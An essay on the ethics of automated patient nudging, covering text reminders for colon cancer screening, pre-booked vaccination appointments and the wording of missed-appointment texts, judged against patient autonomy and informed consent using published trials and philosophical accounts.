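# Digital nudging of patients by automated health systems: autonomy and informed consent

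## How automated systems steer patients, and what autonomy and consent require

Digital nudging of patients is the use of automated messages, booking systems and other software to change what patients do without removing any of their options. Healthcare providers (here including hospitals, clinics, insurers and health authorities) use it to fill vaccination appointments, reduce missed visits and raise cancer screening rates. The software contacts, schedules or converses with patients without a staff member writing each exchange. Providers usually adopt it before anyone asks the patients. The practice therefore bears on two older debates in ethics, about when a person's decision is still her own despite an influence on it and about when medicine needs a patient's permission.

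One typical programme, in Brooklyn, prompts patients to return a stool test that screens for colon cancer. Clinicians at the Family Health Centers at NYU Langone, a network of safety-net clinics, give patients the test kit, but many never send it back. *Behaviorally Informed Text Messaging to Promote Colon Cancer Screening* (Korostoff-Larsson, King and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reminder call from a nurse with up to three automated texts. The first text described the test as easy and potentially life-saving, and gave a date for returning it. The second began "Your provider is waiting to receive" the test, and the third said it was due the next day. Within 21 days, 58.9% of the text group had completed the test, compared with 49.8% of the phone group. The wording may explain only part of that gap, since nurses reached just 209 of the 457 patients due a call.

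### Nudges and other kinds of influence

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" in 2008. They defined it as any feature of the "choice architecture", the way a person's options are presented, that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. *The ethics of nudging* (Schmidt and Engelen, 2020), a survey of the philosophical debate, uses this definition. *Digital Nudging* (Weinmann, Schneider and vom Brocke, 2016) applies the idea to software, defining a digital nudge as a piece of interface design that guides people's behaviour when they make choices on a screen. This definition drops Thaler and Sunstein's two limits, and the paper's list of techniques even includes making incentives more noticeable. For patient messaging it makes sense to restore the limits,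 so that a digital nudge is a feature of a digital message or interface that predictably changes behaviour while leaving every option open and the incentives essentially unchanged.

Defaults and framing are two common kinds of nudge. A default is what happens to a patient who does nothing. Her silence counts as refusal under an opt-in arrangement and as acceptance under an opt-out one. Framing presents the same option in different words or with a different emphasis. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, points out that people are less likely to agree to an operation described as having a 10% chance of failure than to one described as having a 90% chance of success, although the two descriptions are logically equivalent.

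The other ways of influencing a patient are easiest to tell apart in messages about the same thing, so all the messages below concern the stool test. The nudge comes from the Brooklyn programme, and the rest are invented.

| Influence | How it works | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives facts and stops there | "Your kit screens for colon cancer. The clinic accepts kits on weekdays." |
| Persuasion | Offers reasons the patient can weigh | "Regular screening lowers the risk of dying from colon cancer, so we recommend this test at your age." |
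| Nudge | Changes the presentation | "Your colon cancer stool screening test is due tomorrow" |
| Incentive | Changes what the patient gains or pays | "Return your kit this week and we will send you a $25 gift card." |
| Coercion | Threatens serious harm | "If you do not return your kit, we will stop refilling your heart medication." |
| Manipulation | Tricks or pressures, short of a threat | "Your doctor is hurt that you have not returned your kit." |

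Nudging is easier to distinguish from coercion than from providing information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry, most philosophers understand coercion roughly as a threat that a person who refuses will end up far worse off than she is now or ought to be, and no reminder text comes close to that. Schmidt and Engelen exclude providing information from nudging, partly because plain facts do not raise the worries that critics have about nudges. But a provider still has to choose which facts to send, and that choice can steer patients.

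Manipulation has no agreed definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects accounts that mostly treat it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure. The Brooklyn texts fit these accounts to different degrees. "Your provider is waiting" applies a little social pressure, much less than in a standard example where a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The due date, nine days after the order, may count as trickery. The researchers included it because deadlines motivate people, but patients could still complete the test afterwards, and 30 in the text group did so between day 14 and day 21. A patient who thought that she would miss her chance after day nine was mistaken, and nothing in the text corrected that belief. This is much milder than lying about a doctor's hurt feelings,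 but the difference is one of degree.

A common defence of nudging is that no presentation is neutral, because some fact has to come first and some outcome has to follow if the patient does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation responds that a man on a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival out of the door. Schmidt and Engelen, who generally defend nudging, also accept that deliberate design needs a justification that accidental influence does not.

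### One automated outreach from start to finish

A single text is one stage of a longer process. *Sequential choice vs colonoscopy outreach for colorectal cancer screening* (Mehta, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) describes the full process for a trial in 24 primary care clinics of a Philadelphia health system. One group of patients is invited to have a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. A second group gets the same invitation and later a stool test, and a third gets no outreach.

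The process starts when software searches health records for patients aged 50 to 72 who have seen a primary care clinician in the past two years, are at average risk and are overdue for screening. The criteria exclude uninsured patients. Patients notice nothing at this stage, but the provider has already decided which of them it will try to influence.

A statistical model then removes some of those patients. The researchers trained it on 42,451 patients to predict death within three years, since people near the end of life may not benefit from screening. They did not use Medicaid coverage, the public insurance for people on low incomes, as a predictor, to avoid excluding groups that already get too little screening. The model excluded 625 of 19,969 patients. In development, only 26.8% of the patients it flagged at the chosen cut-off died within three years. If the same rate holds for the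 625, about 460 of them will live longer than three years. Excluded patients can still ask for a colonoscopy, but the system does not nudge them towards one.

For the remaining patients in the outreach groups, regional physician leads sign colonoscopy orders in bulk, and each order names the patient's own primary care provider as the authorising clinician. Mehta and colleagues accurately describe this approach as opt-out framing, because the outreach looks like an opt-out but a patient who does nothing still has no colonoscopy. The default does change in the group with the later stool test, where patients who have booked nothing after two months receive a test kit by post.

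Each patient gets a text saying that her provider has already ordered a colonoscopy and explaining how to schedule it. She then has to decide whether to drop something her doctor has apparently arranged, rather than whether to ask for it. The choice of channel affects who sees the message. Patients with an active online account get a portal message, others get a letter, and a recorded voice call replaces the text where texting is unavailable. The clinics could not absorb everyone at once, so the programme contacts about 4,000 patients every two months. Other systems use data on each patient's behaviour to choose the message or the hour it is sent, a practice called adaptive nudging.

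Patients can text back, and the software answers common questions. It sends the next message if a patient has neither booked nor completed a test. A patient who considered colonoscopy and decided against it therefore gets the same messages as one who forgot to book, with a reminder at two months and a final text at four. The sequence starts again the following year. For half of the patients in the outreach groups, a banner in the record also prompts clinic staff to raise screening at the next visit, and a text follows three days later.

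Some providers follow automated outreach with contact from staff. *Colorectal Cancer Screening After Sequential Outreach Components in a Demographically Diverse Cohort* describes a programme in which patients receive a postcard, then a kit with a letter bearing their doctor's photograph and signature, then an automated call and another postcard. Eight weeks after the kit, medical assistants begin contacting patients who have not responded.

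### Three senses of autonomy

Whether such steering wrongs anyone depends on what autonomy is, and writers on nudging use the word in different senses. Vugts, van den Hoven and colleagues (2018), in *How autonomy is understood in discussions on the ethics of nudging*, found 280 appeals to autonomy in 33 articles and sorted them into freedom of choice, agency (the capacity to deliberate and decide) and self-constitution (a person's identity and self-chosen goals). Schmidt and Engelen add the absence of domination, which means that nobody has power over a person unless that person, or someone acting for them, can suitably check it.

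In patient messaging, these ideas about autonomy reduce to three. The first is having options, which depends on the patient's circumstances. The second is freedom from another's control, which trickery, pressure and unchecked power all undermine. The third is acting on her own values, so that what she does follows from what she cares about and from her own reasoning.

A nudge can leave a patient's options open and still weaken her control over the decision and lead her to a choice that conflicts with her values. Imagine a woman in the Philadelphia trial's colonoscopy-only group who dreads the procedure and would gladly do a stool test every year. She learns by text that her doctor has already ordered a colonoscopy. She can ignore the text or ask her doctor about the stool test, but she assumes the order reflects her doctor's judgement of her case and books out of deference. In fact, a regional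 physician signed the order in bulk. The provider chose the wording to produce bookings, and she had no say in that aim and could not see how the order was made. The result also conflicts with her values, since she would have preferred the stool test, which the outreach does not offer. It is unknown how many real patients resemble her, but the researchers plan surveys and 60 interviews that touch on patients' preferences and their view of the outreach, which may give some idea.

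Schmidt and Engelen collect replies from defenders of nudging. Removing the nudge would not make a patient's choice depend purely on her values, because some other arrangement of the options would influence her. If she wants screening but keeps putting it off, the text helps her do what she already values. Accepting a default can also be rational when the person who set it has the patient's interests at heart. Finally, most nudges are weak, so most people who do not want what is offered ignore them.

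The reply about procrastinators seems to me the strongest of these in screening, though it proves less than it might appear to.

The same text message goes to the procrastinator and to the woman who dreads colonoscopy, and counting bookings does not distinguish between them. The weak effect of most nudges does not help the few patients who gave in against their own preferences. Capasso and Umbrello (2021), in *Responsible nudging for social good*, add that designers of digital healthcare nudges may have different goals from the people who receive them.

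### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is medicine's main way of protecting autonomy. It is a voluntary authorisation by a capable person who knows and understands what matters to the decision. This definition has five elements. Capacity is the ability to understand the choice and to make it. Disclosure is the provider's responsibility, and one legal standard requires providers to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. Understanding is a separate element because disclosure often fails to produce it. For instance, people who join clinical trials tend to overestimate how much they will benefit. Voluntariness is freedom from control by others. Authorisation is the act of giving permission. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* includes a longer list by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which adds a professional's recommendation and separates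 the patient's decision from her authorisation.

Authorisation is the hardest requirement of consent for automated outreach to meet, because the outreach so often treats silence as agreement. A patient who holds out her arm to a nurse with a syringe consents without speaking, since both understand the gesture, but silence after a text has no such settled meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent, critics of "presumed consent" in organ donation make the same point, arguing that silence may not be treated as consent unless a convention gives it that meaning. Defenders answer that an easy opt-out keeps the patient in charge, but this assumes that she received the message, and in Brooklyn 85 of 1,537 texts did not arrive.

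Nudges can also affect whether consent is voluntary, but they do not automatically invalidate it. Kiener imagines a patient whose prejudice against her doctor stops her from believing a cancer diagnosis. The medical team sends in a nurse whom she is biased to trust, and he asks her only to take the evidence seriously. She then weighs the evidence and agrees to surgery because of it. The influence was hidden, hard to resist and dependent on an irrational bias, yet Kiener judges her consent valid because it came from her own deliberation. In a contrasting case, an investigator ambushes a man on live television and asks him to join a trial. The man sees what is happening and agrees under the audience's gaze. Kiener concludes that a nudge undermines voluntary consent when the nudger could not justify it to the patient. For automated outreach, the useful distinction is between getting a patient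 to consider a question and getting her to answer it in a particular way.

### Five things a patient may agree to

A patient's yes always has an object, and automated systems involve at least five. She may accept one and refuse another.

The most familiar kind of consent is to a treatment or procedure. A colonoscopy is invasive and needs its own consent, even if a text message led the patient to book it. Routine care such as a blood draw usually goes ahead without forms or lengthy disclosure.

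A patient may want the stool test but not texts about it. The Brooklyn researchers excluded patients who had opted out of texting, and those patients continued to receive usual care.

A provider also has to search a patient's record to find out whether she is overdue for care, and it may use thousands of records to build a model. A patient who agrees to receive reminders has not obviously agreed to either use. Some ethicists doubt that individual consent protects patients much here, because the main danger in research on anonymised records is a security breach, and few patients can assess that risk.

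Consent also covers dealing with an AI. A patient may talk to software directly, or a clinician may rely on a model that the patient never encounters. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), a doctoral thesis on AI in medicine, devotes a chapter to whether clinicians must disclose their use of machine learning. Disclosure alone would notify patients of this use without asking their permission.

Research is the last of the five, and its rules are usually stricter than those for equally intrusive care. An ethics committee can still grant a waiver of consent, which lets researchers study people without first getting their agreement. US regulations allow this for many studies that pose no more than minimal risk. The University of Pennsylvania's review board granted such a waiver for the Philadelphia trial. In Brooklyn, a hospital committee classed the randomised comparison as quality improvement,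 so the study didn't need participants' consent. The health centres in *Leveraging Text Messaging and Behavior Theory to Improve Colorectal Cancer Screening* also assigned patients to different messages at random. Patients could opt out of the texts as usual, but they had no comparable way to decline the experiment before it began.

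## Vaccination appointments booked without asking the patient

In the Philadelphia screening programme, patients who ignored every message about their colonoscopy had no appointment. Some vaccination programmes go further. The provider books a date, time and place for each patient before telling her, and the appointment stands if she does nothing. This makes the appointment opt-out but not the vaccine, because she still has to attend to receive it.

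Most of the programmes that researchers have studied announced the booking by letter, but the provider could just as well announce it by text, because the default is the entry in the schedule. Booking software can make such entries for a whole population at once.

### Flu-shot appointments

Gretchen Chapman and her colleagues published a trial of this default in JAMA in 2010. They gave 239 university employees a flu-shot appointment and left another 239 to book their own. In the opt-out group, 45% had the shot at the campus clinic, compared with 33% in the opt-in group. The participants were employees rather than patients, and the researchers counted only shots at that clinic, so they could have counted an employee who would otherwise have gone to her usual pharmacy as an additional vaccination.

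Chapman, Li and colleagues (2016) report those figures in *Default clinic appointments promote influenza vaccination uptake without a displacement effect* and describe a second trial meant to check for such switching. They randomly assigned patients of a medical practice in suburban New Jersey to three groups and included 886 patients in the analysis. The opt-out group got a letter with an early-morning appointment in September or October, which they could reschedule or cancel. The opt-in group got a letter inviting them to make such an appointment, and the third group got no letter. Anyone with an appointment, including patients who had made their own, received an automatic reminder call the day before.

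By the following March, 27% of the opt-out group had had a flu shot somewhere in the practice, compared with 18% of the opt-in group and 17% of the patients who weren't sent a letter. Inviting patients to book had almost no effect, while booking for them raised vaccination by about ten percentage points. That gap consists of default-followers, patients who would accept under an opt-out arrangement but not under an opt-in one. We can't tell from the gap alone which arrangement suits their preferences better.

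Of the 295 opt-out patients, 131 cancelled the appointment, ten moved it and 154 did nothing. That left 164 appointments in the schedule, but only 47 patients came. The other 117 (71%) did not show up, although 16 of them had a flu shot at an ordinary visit to the practice. Every patient who had booked their own appointment came. The opt-out group had 28 more vaccinated patients than the opt-in group, so about four appointments went unused for each additional patient vaccinated. Chapman and colleagues warn that this could be a heavy burden unless a practice is willing to overbook.

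The evidence on switching is weaker than the paper's title suggests. About 300 patients returned a survey asking where they had been vaccinated. In the opt-out group, 74% reported getting a flu shot somewhere, compared with 65% of the opt-in group and 66% of the group without a letter. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for age and the previous year's vaccination. Shots outside the practice were also a little less common in the opt-out group, at 38% compared with 44% and 48% in the other two groups. That difference could be due to chance or to some of the switching the researchers were looking for.

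### Covid-19 appointments

During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities applied the same default to much larger groups. The clearest evidence comes from *Nudging COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake by Changing the Default* (Tentori, Pighin and colleagues, 2022), a randomised trial in a part of northern Italy where vaccine hesitancy was high. The researchers sent letters to 2,000 adults in their fifties. Half received instructions for booking a vaccination, and half received a booked appointment with instructions for changing it. The review *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* notes that the researchers compared the groups after only 19 days, so the trial cannot show whether those who had to book for themselves caught up later.

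Uppsala was the only one of Sweden's 21 regions to send booked appointments to everyone aged 16–17 and 50–59, which created a natural experiment. *When do Default Nudges Work?* (Bonander, Ekman and Jakobsson, 2023) compared Uppsala with a weighted average of other regions, chosen to resemble it before the letters went out. *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination appointment letters on uptake by sociodemographic characteristics* (Varotsis, Hammar and colleagues, 2025) compared residents within Uppsala. Those born in 1971 or earlier got a letter with a booked appointment, while slightly younger residents got a text telling them to book for themselves. People born just before and just after the cutoff should otherwise be much alike. However, the letter was about 260 words long and the text about 24, so the two groups differed in more than whether an appointment had been booked for them.

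The largest and most recent study, *Pre-Booked Vaccination Appointments as a Nudge* (Moeller, Halla and Thomas, 2026), followed 451,103 Austrian adults who were still unvaccinated at the end of November 2021. Vaccines had long been free by then, and many centres accepted people without an appointment. Three of the federal states in the sample posted people booked appointments, and two did not.

| Study | People compared | Vaccinated without a booked appointment | Vaccinated with one |
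|---|---|---|---|
| Tentori and colleagues | Italians aged 50–59, assigned at random | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| Bonander and colleagues | Uppsala and comparison regions, aged 16–17 | 72.8% | 84.5% |
| Bonander and colleagues | Uppsala and comparison regions, aged 50–59 | 89.6% | 93.3% |
| Varotsis and colleagues | Uppsala residents born just before and just after the cut-off | 91.95% | About 93.9% |
| Moeller and colleagues | Unvaccinated Austrian adults | About 0.35% on an average day | 0.8 points more on the appointment day |

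The Austrian letters led to eight additional vaccinations per 1,000 appointments. This effect is much smaller than the others, but the recipients had already passed up months of free vaccination. Over the next 99 days, vaccination in the states that sent letters did not fall below the level in the other states, so the letters seem to have produced new vaccinations rather than brought forward ones that would have happened anyway.

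Bonander and colleagues interpret the Swedish age gap as a sign that defaults work best on people with little at stake. Covid-19 was at least 100 times as likely to kill an infected person in their fifties as an infected teenager, and the increase in vaccination among the older group did not hold up in all of the study's checks. But without the letters, about 27% of the teenagers and 10% of the older group would have stayed unvaccinated. The letters led an estimated 43% of those teenagers and about 35% of those older people to get vaccinated. These shares are fairly close, so the default may have had a smaller effect on people in their fifties largely because fewer of them would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated.

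No-shows also depend on how many people want the vaccine. Takebayashi, Namba and colleagues (2024), in *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?*, studied a Japanese city that booked Covid-19 appointments for most residents under 65. Of these residents, 11.3% missed the first appointment without cancelling beforehand, compared with 71% in New Jersey. First-dose coverage among those aged 20–64 reached 88.7%, compared with 72.7% to 83.2% in nearby opt-in cities. Because the study included only one opt-out city, it is unclear how much of that difference came from the default.

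Cancer screening programmes use the same default, and studies there also find higher attendance. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, pooled six estimates and found 88% higher odds of attending when the invitation included a date and time. *The effect of different combinations of open invitations and timed appointments*, also from 2026, found that attendance in England's breast screening programme was between 3 and 19 percentage points higher with timed appointments than with open invitations.

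### Why a booked slot brings people in

The simplest explanation is that a booked appointment saves effort, because a patient who would like a flu shot no longer has to find the number, call and compare dates. Patients may also take the booking as a recommendation, since a practice is unlikely to reserve a slot for something it thinks is pointless. Or the booking may shift the patient's reference point, which is what she measures gains and losses against, so that cancelling feels like giving up something she already has.

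If the New Jersey letter had worked by persuading patients that their doctor thought flu shots important, more of them should also have asked for one at their next check-up or at a pharmacy. Chapman and colleagues found no such increase. Persuasion could explain this only if patients took the letter as a very narrow recommendation, such as "my doctor wants me to get a flu shot at the clinic", so they think it more likely that the letter worked because the booked appointment saved patients effort.

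Differences in who responded also suggest that the letters work by reducing effort. In Upper Austria, the state with the most precise appointment dates, the letter raised vaccination on the day by 2.1 percentage points among people with only compulsory schooling and by 0.5 points among graduates. The effect was 1.6 points in the bottom quarter of incomes and 0.4 in the top quarter. In municipalities where an anti-vaccination party had done well, the effect was half as large as elsewhere. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the letters removed practical obstacles and did little to change minds. A press release from Uppsala University, *Difficult decisions led to unequal vaccination rates*, describes a similar result for people with lower cognitive ability. In Uppsala, that group reached 80% vaccination in 40 days, 140 days sooner than in Sweden as a whole.

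In a survey experiment, a default doesn't save anyone the effort of booking, so any effect must come from what it signals or how it feels. De Ridder, Adriaanse and colleagues (2023), in *How does nudging the COVID-19 vaccine play out*, asked 884 unvaccinated Dutch adults when they would want a Covid-19 vaccination. Marking "next week" as the default made no detectable difference to their answers. This fits the explanation that default appointments work by saving effort, although people may treat a pre-marked box in a survey less seriously than an appointment from their own doctor.

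None of this rules out the reference point as an explanation. The Austrian health ministry wrote that a vaccination "was reserved for you", and de Ridder and colleagues mention earlier research in which messages stressing ownership of a dose improved uptake. A clean test would keep the booking fixed and vary only the sense of ownership, which the appointment trials did not do. The New Jersey trial also did not separate the effect of the default from that of the reminder call. The practice called everyone with an appointment, up to 164 patients in the opt-out group but only 15 in the opt-in group, so the calls may account for some of the ten-point gain.

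### Control over the decision

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing", however many options they leave her (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). A passage reproduced by Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* compares a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law forces her to with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer acceptable options but still chooses, while the message bypasses the man's judgement. Hausman and Welch find that alarming even when it is for his own good.

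Hausman adds in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that such nudges correct flaws in people's deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that cause those flaws. With flu shots, for example, inertia keeps a patient from booking an appointment, and once the practice has booked one for her by default, inertia keeps her from cancelling it.

Saghai (2013) defends some nudges that work through automatic thinking. On this account, an influence preserves a person's freedom of choice if it leaves her options in place and does not control her. It does not control her if she could easily refrain from the act when she does not want to do it. In a reply to critics, Saghai explains that this requires her to be able to recognise that the influence conflicts with her own goals and to resolve the conflict in her own favour, both with relatively little effort.

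A patient who reads the letter and does not want a flu shot can simply stay at home. Few influences would be easier to resist. A patient who does nothing about the booked appointment remains unvaccinated, whereas a citizen who does nothing under presumed consent for organ donation becomes a donor.

In New Jersey, 84% of the opt-out group either cancelled or did not show up, but the no-shows do not prove that the default was easy to resist. De Marco remarks in a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that people who write about resistible nudges rarely explain what resisting one consists of. A patient who forgot her appointment may even have wanted the shot. The default failed to move her, but she did not recognise a conflict with her goals and resolve it.

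A letter cannot have controlled a patient who never opens it, and nobody will vaccinate her in her absence. But her silence is not agreement either. In New Jersey, 154 patients did nothing, and the researchers could not tell those who were content with the appointment from those who had not heard of it. Some of the latter may have first learned of the appointment from the automatic call, which left them a day to think about it. The practice asked every patient to sign a consent form immediately before the injection, and this form, rather than the unanswered letter, authorised the vaccination.

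Saghai's test is harder to pass when a patient feels bound to keep appointments. Chapman and colleagues suspect that the reminder call makes many patients feel obligated to come. A patient who shrugs off letters from the clinic can simply ignore the booking, but one who hates to waste a nurse's time has to cancel, and how easily she can do so depends on the provider. In Uppsala, recipients could cancel without consequences and book again later. The sample Austrian letter that Moeller and colleagues reproduce explains how to book a different time online and gives a telephone number for questions, but it does not explain how to decline or mention that there was no penalty for staying away.

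In the same letter, the ministry also warns that more and more places in Austria admit only people who are vaccinated or have recovered from Covid-19, and links vaccination to leading a normal life without problems. The ministry was describing a real rule and added no new penalty. Still, a recipient who kept the appointment because of this warning was responding to a restriction rather than to the convenience of a booked slot. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate combines the effect of the appointment with that of the information in the letter.

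This affects how to interpret the larger effects among poorer, less educated and foreign-born Austrians. The researchers' interpretation is that these people found it harder to arrange a vaccination, and the letter helped. But some of them may have mistaken an official letter with a date and an address for a summons, or not known that they could ignore it. Either explanation would fit the same results. The weaker response where an anti-vaccination party was popular suggests that people with firm objections had little trouble refusing, but the party's popularity was measured by area, not for each person. Moeller and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the difference was not statistically significant when they analysed all the characteristics together. Interviews with those who came would help more than another regression to establish why they did.

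The lack of complaints about the Japanese city's opt-out system reassures Takebayashi and colleagues, but it is weak evidence that patients did not mind, because people who do not notice that they have been steered have no reason to complain. There are signs of dissatisfaction in face-to-face care. *Nudging toward vaccination* (Reñosa, Landicho and colleagues, 2021) describes an American study of conversations about childhood vaccines. When clinicians presumed that parents would vaccinate that day, more parents accepted, but they were less satisfied with the visit than parents whom clinicians had invited to decide together.

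The strength of Hausman and Welch's objection depends on why the default works. The objection barely applies when the letter merely saves a willing patient the trouble of booking. If she infers that her doctor recommends the vaccine, and her doctor does, she has learned something true. The objection is strongest when she comes because she feels guilty about leaving a slot empty or is reluctant to give up an appointment she never asked for, because neither feeling is related to whether the vaccine is good for her. The evidence suggests that the default works mainly by saving effort, so most patients who come probably lose little control. A reluctant patient who comes because she could not find out how to cancel does lose control, and a provider could prevent this by adding a sentence to the letter explaining how to cancel.

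### Telling patients about the default

A provider might also explain why it booked the appointment. Patients can usually see that a default exists, since the letter gives the date and says they may change it, but they are less likely to see its purpose. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges such as defaults work "better in the dark", because people who learn of one will realise that they were not fully in control and correct for it. If that is right, explaining the purpose of the default would make it less effective.

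Experiments have mostly not found that telling people about a default weakens its effect. George Loewenstein and colleagues studied defaults in advance directives, documents in which people state what care they want if they later become unable to decide. They told people about the default after it had had a chance to influence their choices. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) lists that experiment among several that found no evidence that disclosure makes defaults less effective. Advance directives are a severe test of whether defaults still work when disclosed, since one would expect people to hold firm views about their own deaths.

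Paunov and colleagues then tested whether the reason for the disclosure matters. In two online experiments with about 360 participants, people chose how long a research study they wanted to take part in. There were five length categories, and the website had preselected 11 to 13 minutes. Pay was the same for every length. Some participants got no explanation of the default. Others read what it was for and were told either that the law required this disclosure or that the organisers had volunteered it.

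In the first experiment, 61% of participants kept the default when given no explanation, 57% when given the legally required one and 94% when given the voluntary one. Layout may account for some of the increase, because the voluntary message was in large type with a bright frame. In the second experiment, both messages were equally prominent, and the figures were 44% with no explanation, 53% with the required one and 71% with the voluntary one. Questions afterwards showed that more than four in five participants had noticed the preselection, but without an explanation only 33% in the first experiment and 50% in the second could identify its purpose.

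The researchers' earlier work suggests that people who receive a voluntary explanation see the organisers as more sincere and cooperate for that reason. This should reassure providers who worry about losing patients, but disclosure may not restore the patient's control, because an explanation that raises compliance by 30 points is itself an influence. A patient may keep her appointment because the hospital was frank with her, which is no more a reason to get a flu shot than an empty slot would be. The experiments also involved only a few minutes of a volunteer's time, and Paunov and colleagues warn that disclosure may work differently when a default runs against people's interests or convictions.

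De Ridder and colleagues tested disclosure in a Dutch survey about vaccination. One group read that the marked option was called a nudge, that research shows people take account of marked options, and that they could still make their own choice. This changed neither their choices nor how free they felt in making them. The result provides little evidence on whether disclosure cancels the effect of a default, because the default had no effect even when it was undisclosed. With or without a nudge, people who had made up their minds, whether for early vaccination or against vaccination altogether, felt more autonomous than those who were undecided or wanted to wait.

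*Thinking about default enrollment lowers vaccination intentions and public support* (Banerjee, John and colleagues, 2024) reports a less reassuring result from a survey of 24,303 people in the G7 countries about an imagined booster campaign. Some read that the government would enrol every adult automatically and that a local clinic would call to arrange a time, with the option to decline. Others read that anyone who wanted a booster would have to call the clinic. Half of each group also had to write down what they thought of the policy.

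Automatic enrolment lowered people's stated intention to get the booster by 0.065 points on a six-point scale. Writing about the ordinary booking system lowered it by 0.058, and automatic enrolment and writing together lowered it by 0.125, almost exactly the sum of the two. Reflection therefore seems to have lowered intention by about the same amount under either system. Approval of the policy fell measurably only among people who had both read about automatic enrolment and stopped to think about it. All these changes are very small and concern an imagined policy. In the real campaigns, booked appointments raised vaccination.

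None of these experiments both gave patients a real appointment and plainly explained why it had been booked. A provider could test this cheaply by adding two sentences to half of its letters: "We booked this time because people are more likely to come when they have one. If you do not want it, reply NO, and your care will not change." Based on the experiments so far, the provider would probably lose few vaccinations, and patients who dislike wasting appointments could easily cancel.

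To deal with the empty slots, Chapman and colleagues suggest a bigger change, requiring patients to confirm the appointment if they want to keep it. This would make the arrangement opt-in again, with a suggested time. It would prevent most no-shows, and no patient would have an appointment she had never heard of. But it would also bring back a little of the effort that the default had saved, and if saved effort is what makes booked appointments work, some of the additional vaccinations would be lost.

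## The wording of reminders: missed-appointment texts in London and vaccination letters in Denmark

A provider can also change the wording of its messages without changing its booking system. A reworded text costs no more to send, and software can assign wordings to patients at random and record how each group responds. Researchers have tested wording this way in reminders for hospital appointments in London and in electronic letters urging people in Denmark to get a flu vaccination.

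### What a missed appointment costs

Patients in England missed about 5.5 million hospital outpatient appointments in 2012–13, or 9.3% of the total. Surveys suggest that forgetting is the main reason, so many hospitals send reminders by text. In *Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments*, Hallsworth, Berry and colleagues (2015) examined whether the wording matters. They worked with Barts Health, a London hospital group within the National Health Service (NHS). The company that sent the group's texts used software to randomly assign each appointment one of four wordings, and patients got the text five days beforehand. The first trial, in the winter of 2013–14, covered 10,111 appointments, and the second, the following spring, covered 9,848.

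| Trial | What set the text apart | Missed | Attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Existing text, which refers patients to their appointment letter for the number to call | 11.1% | 77.6% |
| First | Gives the number for cancelling | 9.8% | 77.7% |
| First | "9 out of 10 people attend" | 10.0% | 76.7% |
| First | "Not attending costs NHS £160 approx" | 8.4% | 78.9% |
| Second | "Not attending costs NHS £160 approx" | 8.2% | 79.0% |
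| Second | "Not attending wastes NHS money" | 9.9% | 78.5% |
| Second | "Please be fair to others waiting" | 10.7% | 76.2% |
| Second | Asks patients to attend or cancel, "or we will record as a missed appt" | 9.6% | 77.1% |

An appointment counted as missed if the patient neither came nor cancelled. Patients or the hospital cancelled the remaining appointments in each row.

The £160 text cut missed appointments by about a quarter compared with the existing text, but it also added the opening "We are expecting you" and the number for cancelling. Hallsworth and colleagues argue that these additions did not produce the effect, because the "9 out of 10" text shared them and did not significantly reduce missed appointments. However, that text's missed-appointment rate was still 1.1 percentage points lower than the existing text's, and a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect that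 small. The second trial better isolates the effect of stating the cost, since all four of its texts had the same opening and gave the number. The £160 text did better than the appeal to fairness by 2.5 points and better than the general remark about waste by 1.7 points, although the second difference only just reached statistical significance.

It is less clear that the £160 text brought more patients in. Attendance rose by 1.3 points in the first trial, about half as much as missed appointments fell, and the rise could be due to chance. The rest of the fall corresponds to more cancellations by patients or the hospital. A cancellation still helps the hospital, which may have time to offer the slot to someone else. It also suits a patient who has decided not to come and now has an easy way to say so. The "9 out of 10" text emphasised attendance, but it produced a statistically significant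 rise in cancellations, from 8.8% to 10.5%.

### A text that serves the hospital

Defenders of nudging usually argue that it benefits the person being nudged. In *Nudging and informed consent* (2013), the philosopher Shlomo Cohen describes nudging as steering people's decisions to make them better off without violating their free choice. The £160 text mentions the health service's money but not the patient's health, and the hospital benefits when fewer slots go unused. The patient may benefit too, because she gets her care and because fewer missed appointments mean shorter waits for everyone, but the text mentions neither benefit.

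Appealing to cost does not make the text worse than one about the patient's health. Many people care about wasting public money, and a patient who had not thought about the cost of a missed appointment now has a reason to weigh against her other plans. The text also makes the hospital's interest clear, whereas the letters announcing booked vaccination appointments did not explain why appointments were booked by default. But the hospital has to justify the text by saying that she owes some consideration to other patients and taxpayers, and that what it told her about the cost is true. It cannot rely on the argument that attendance is good for her.

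The £160 figure is only loosely accurate. Hallsworth and colleagues took standard prices from the NHS tariff and averaged those for first and follow-up appointments in the five specialties they studied. The result is roughly what an appointment is worth, not how much money the NHS loses when a patient misses one. The hospital pays its staff whether or not the patient comes, and if the clinic has overbooked, someone else may use the slot. The researchers expected patients to see a missed appointment as an opportunity cost, a lost chance to use the time for something else, and they named a sum to make that cost more noticeable. Some patients will have thought that missing an appointment took £160 out of the NHS budget.

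The sum also seems to have made the text effective, since the text about wasting NHS money made much the same complaint without a figure and did worse. So the hospital would find the most persuasive part of the message the hardest to defend if a patient asked where it came from. "An appointment like yours costs the NHS about £160 to provide" would be more accurate and would still fit in a text. The hospital could test whether this wording is as effective.

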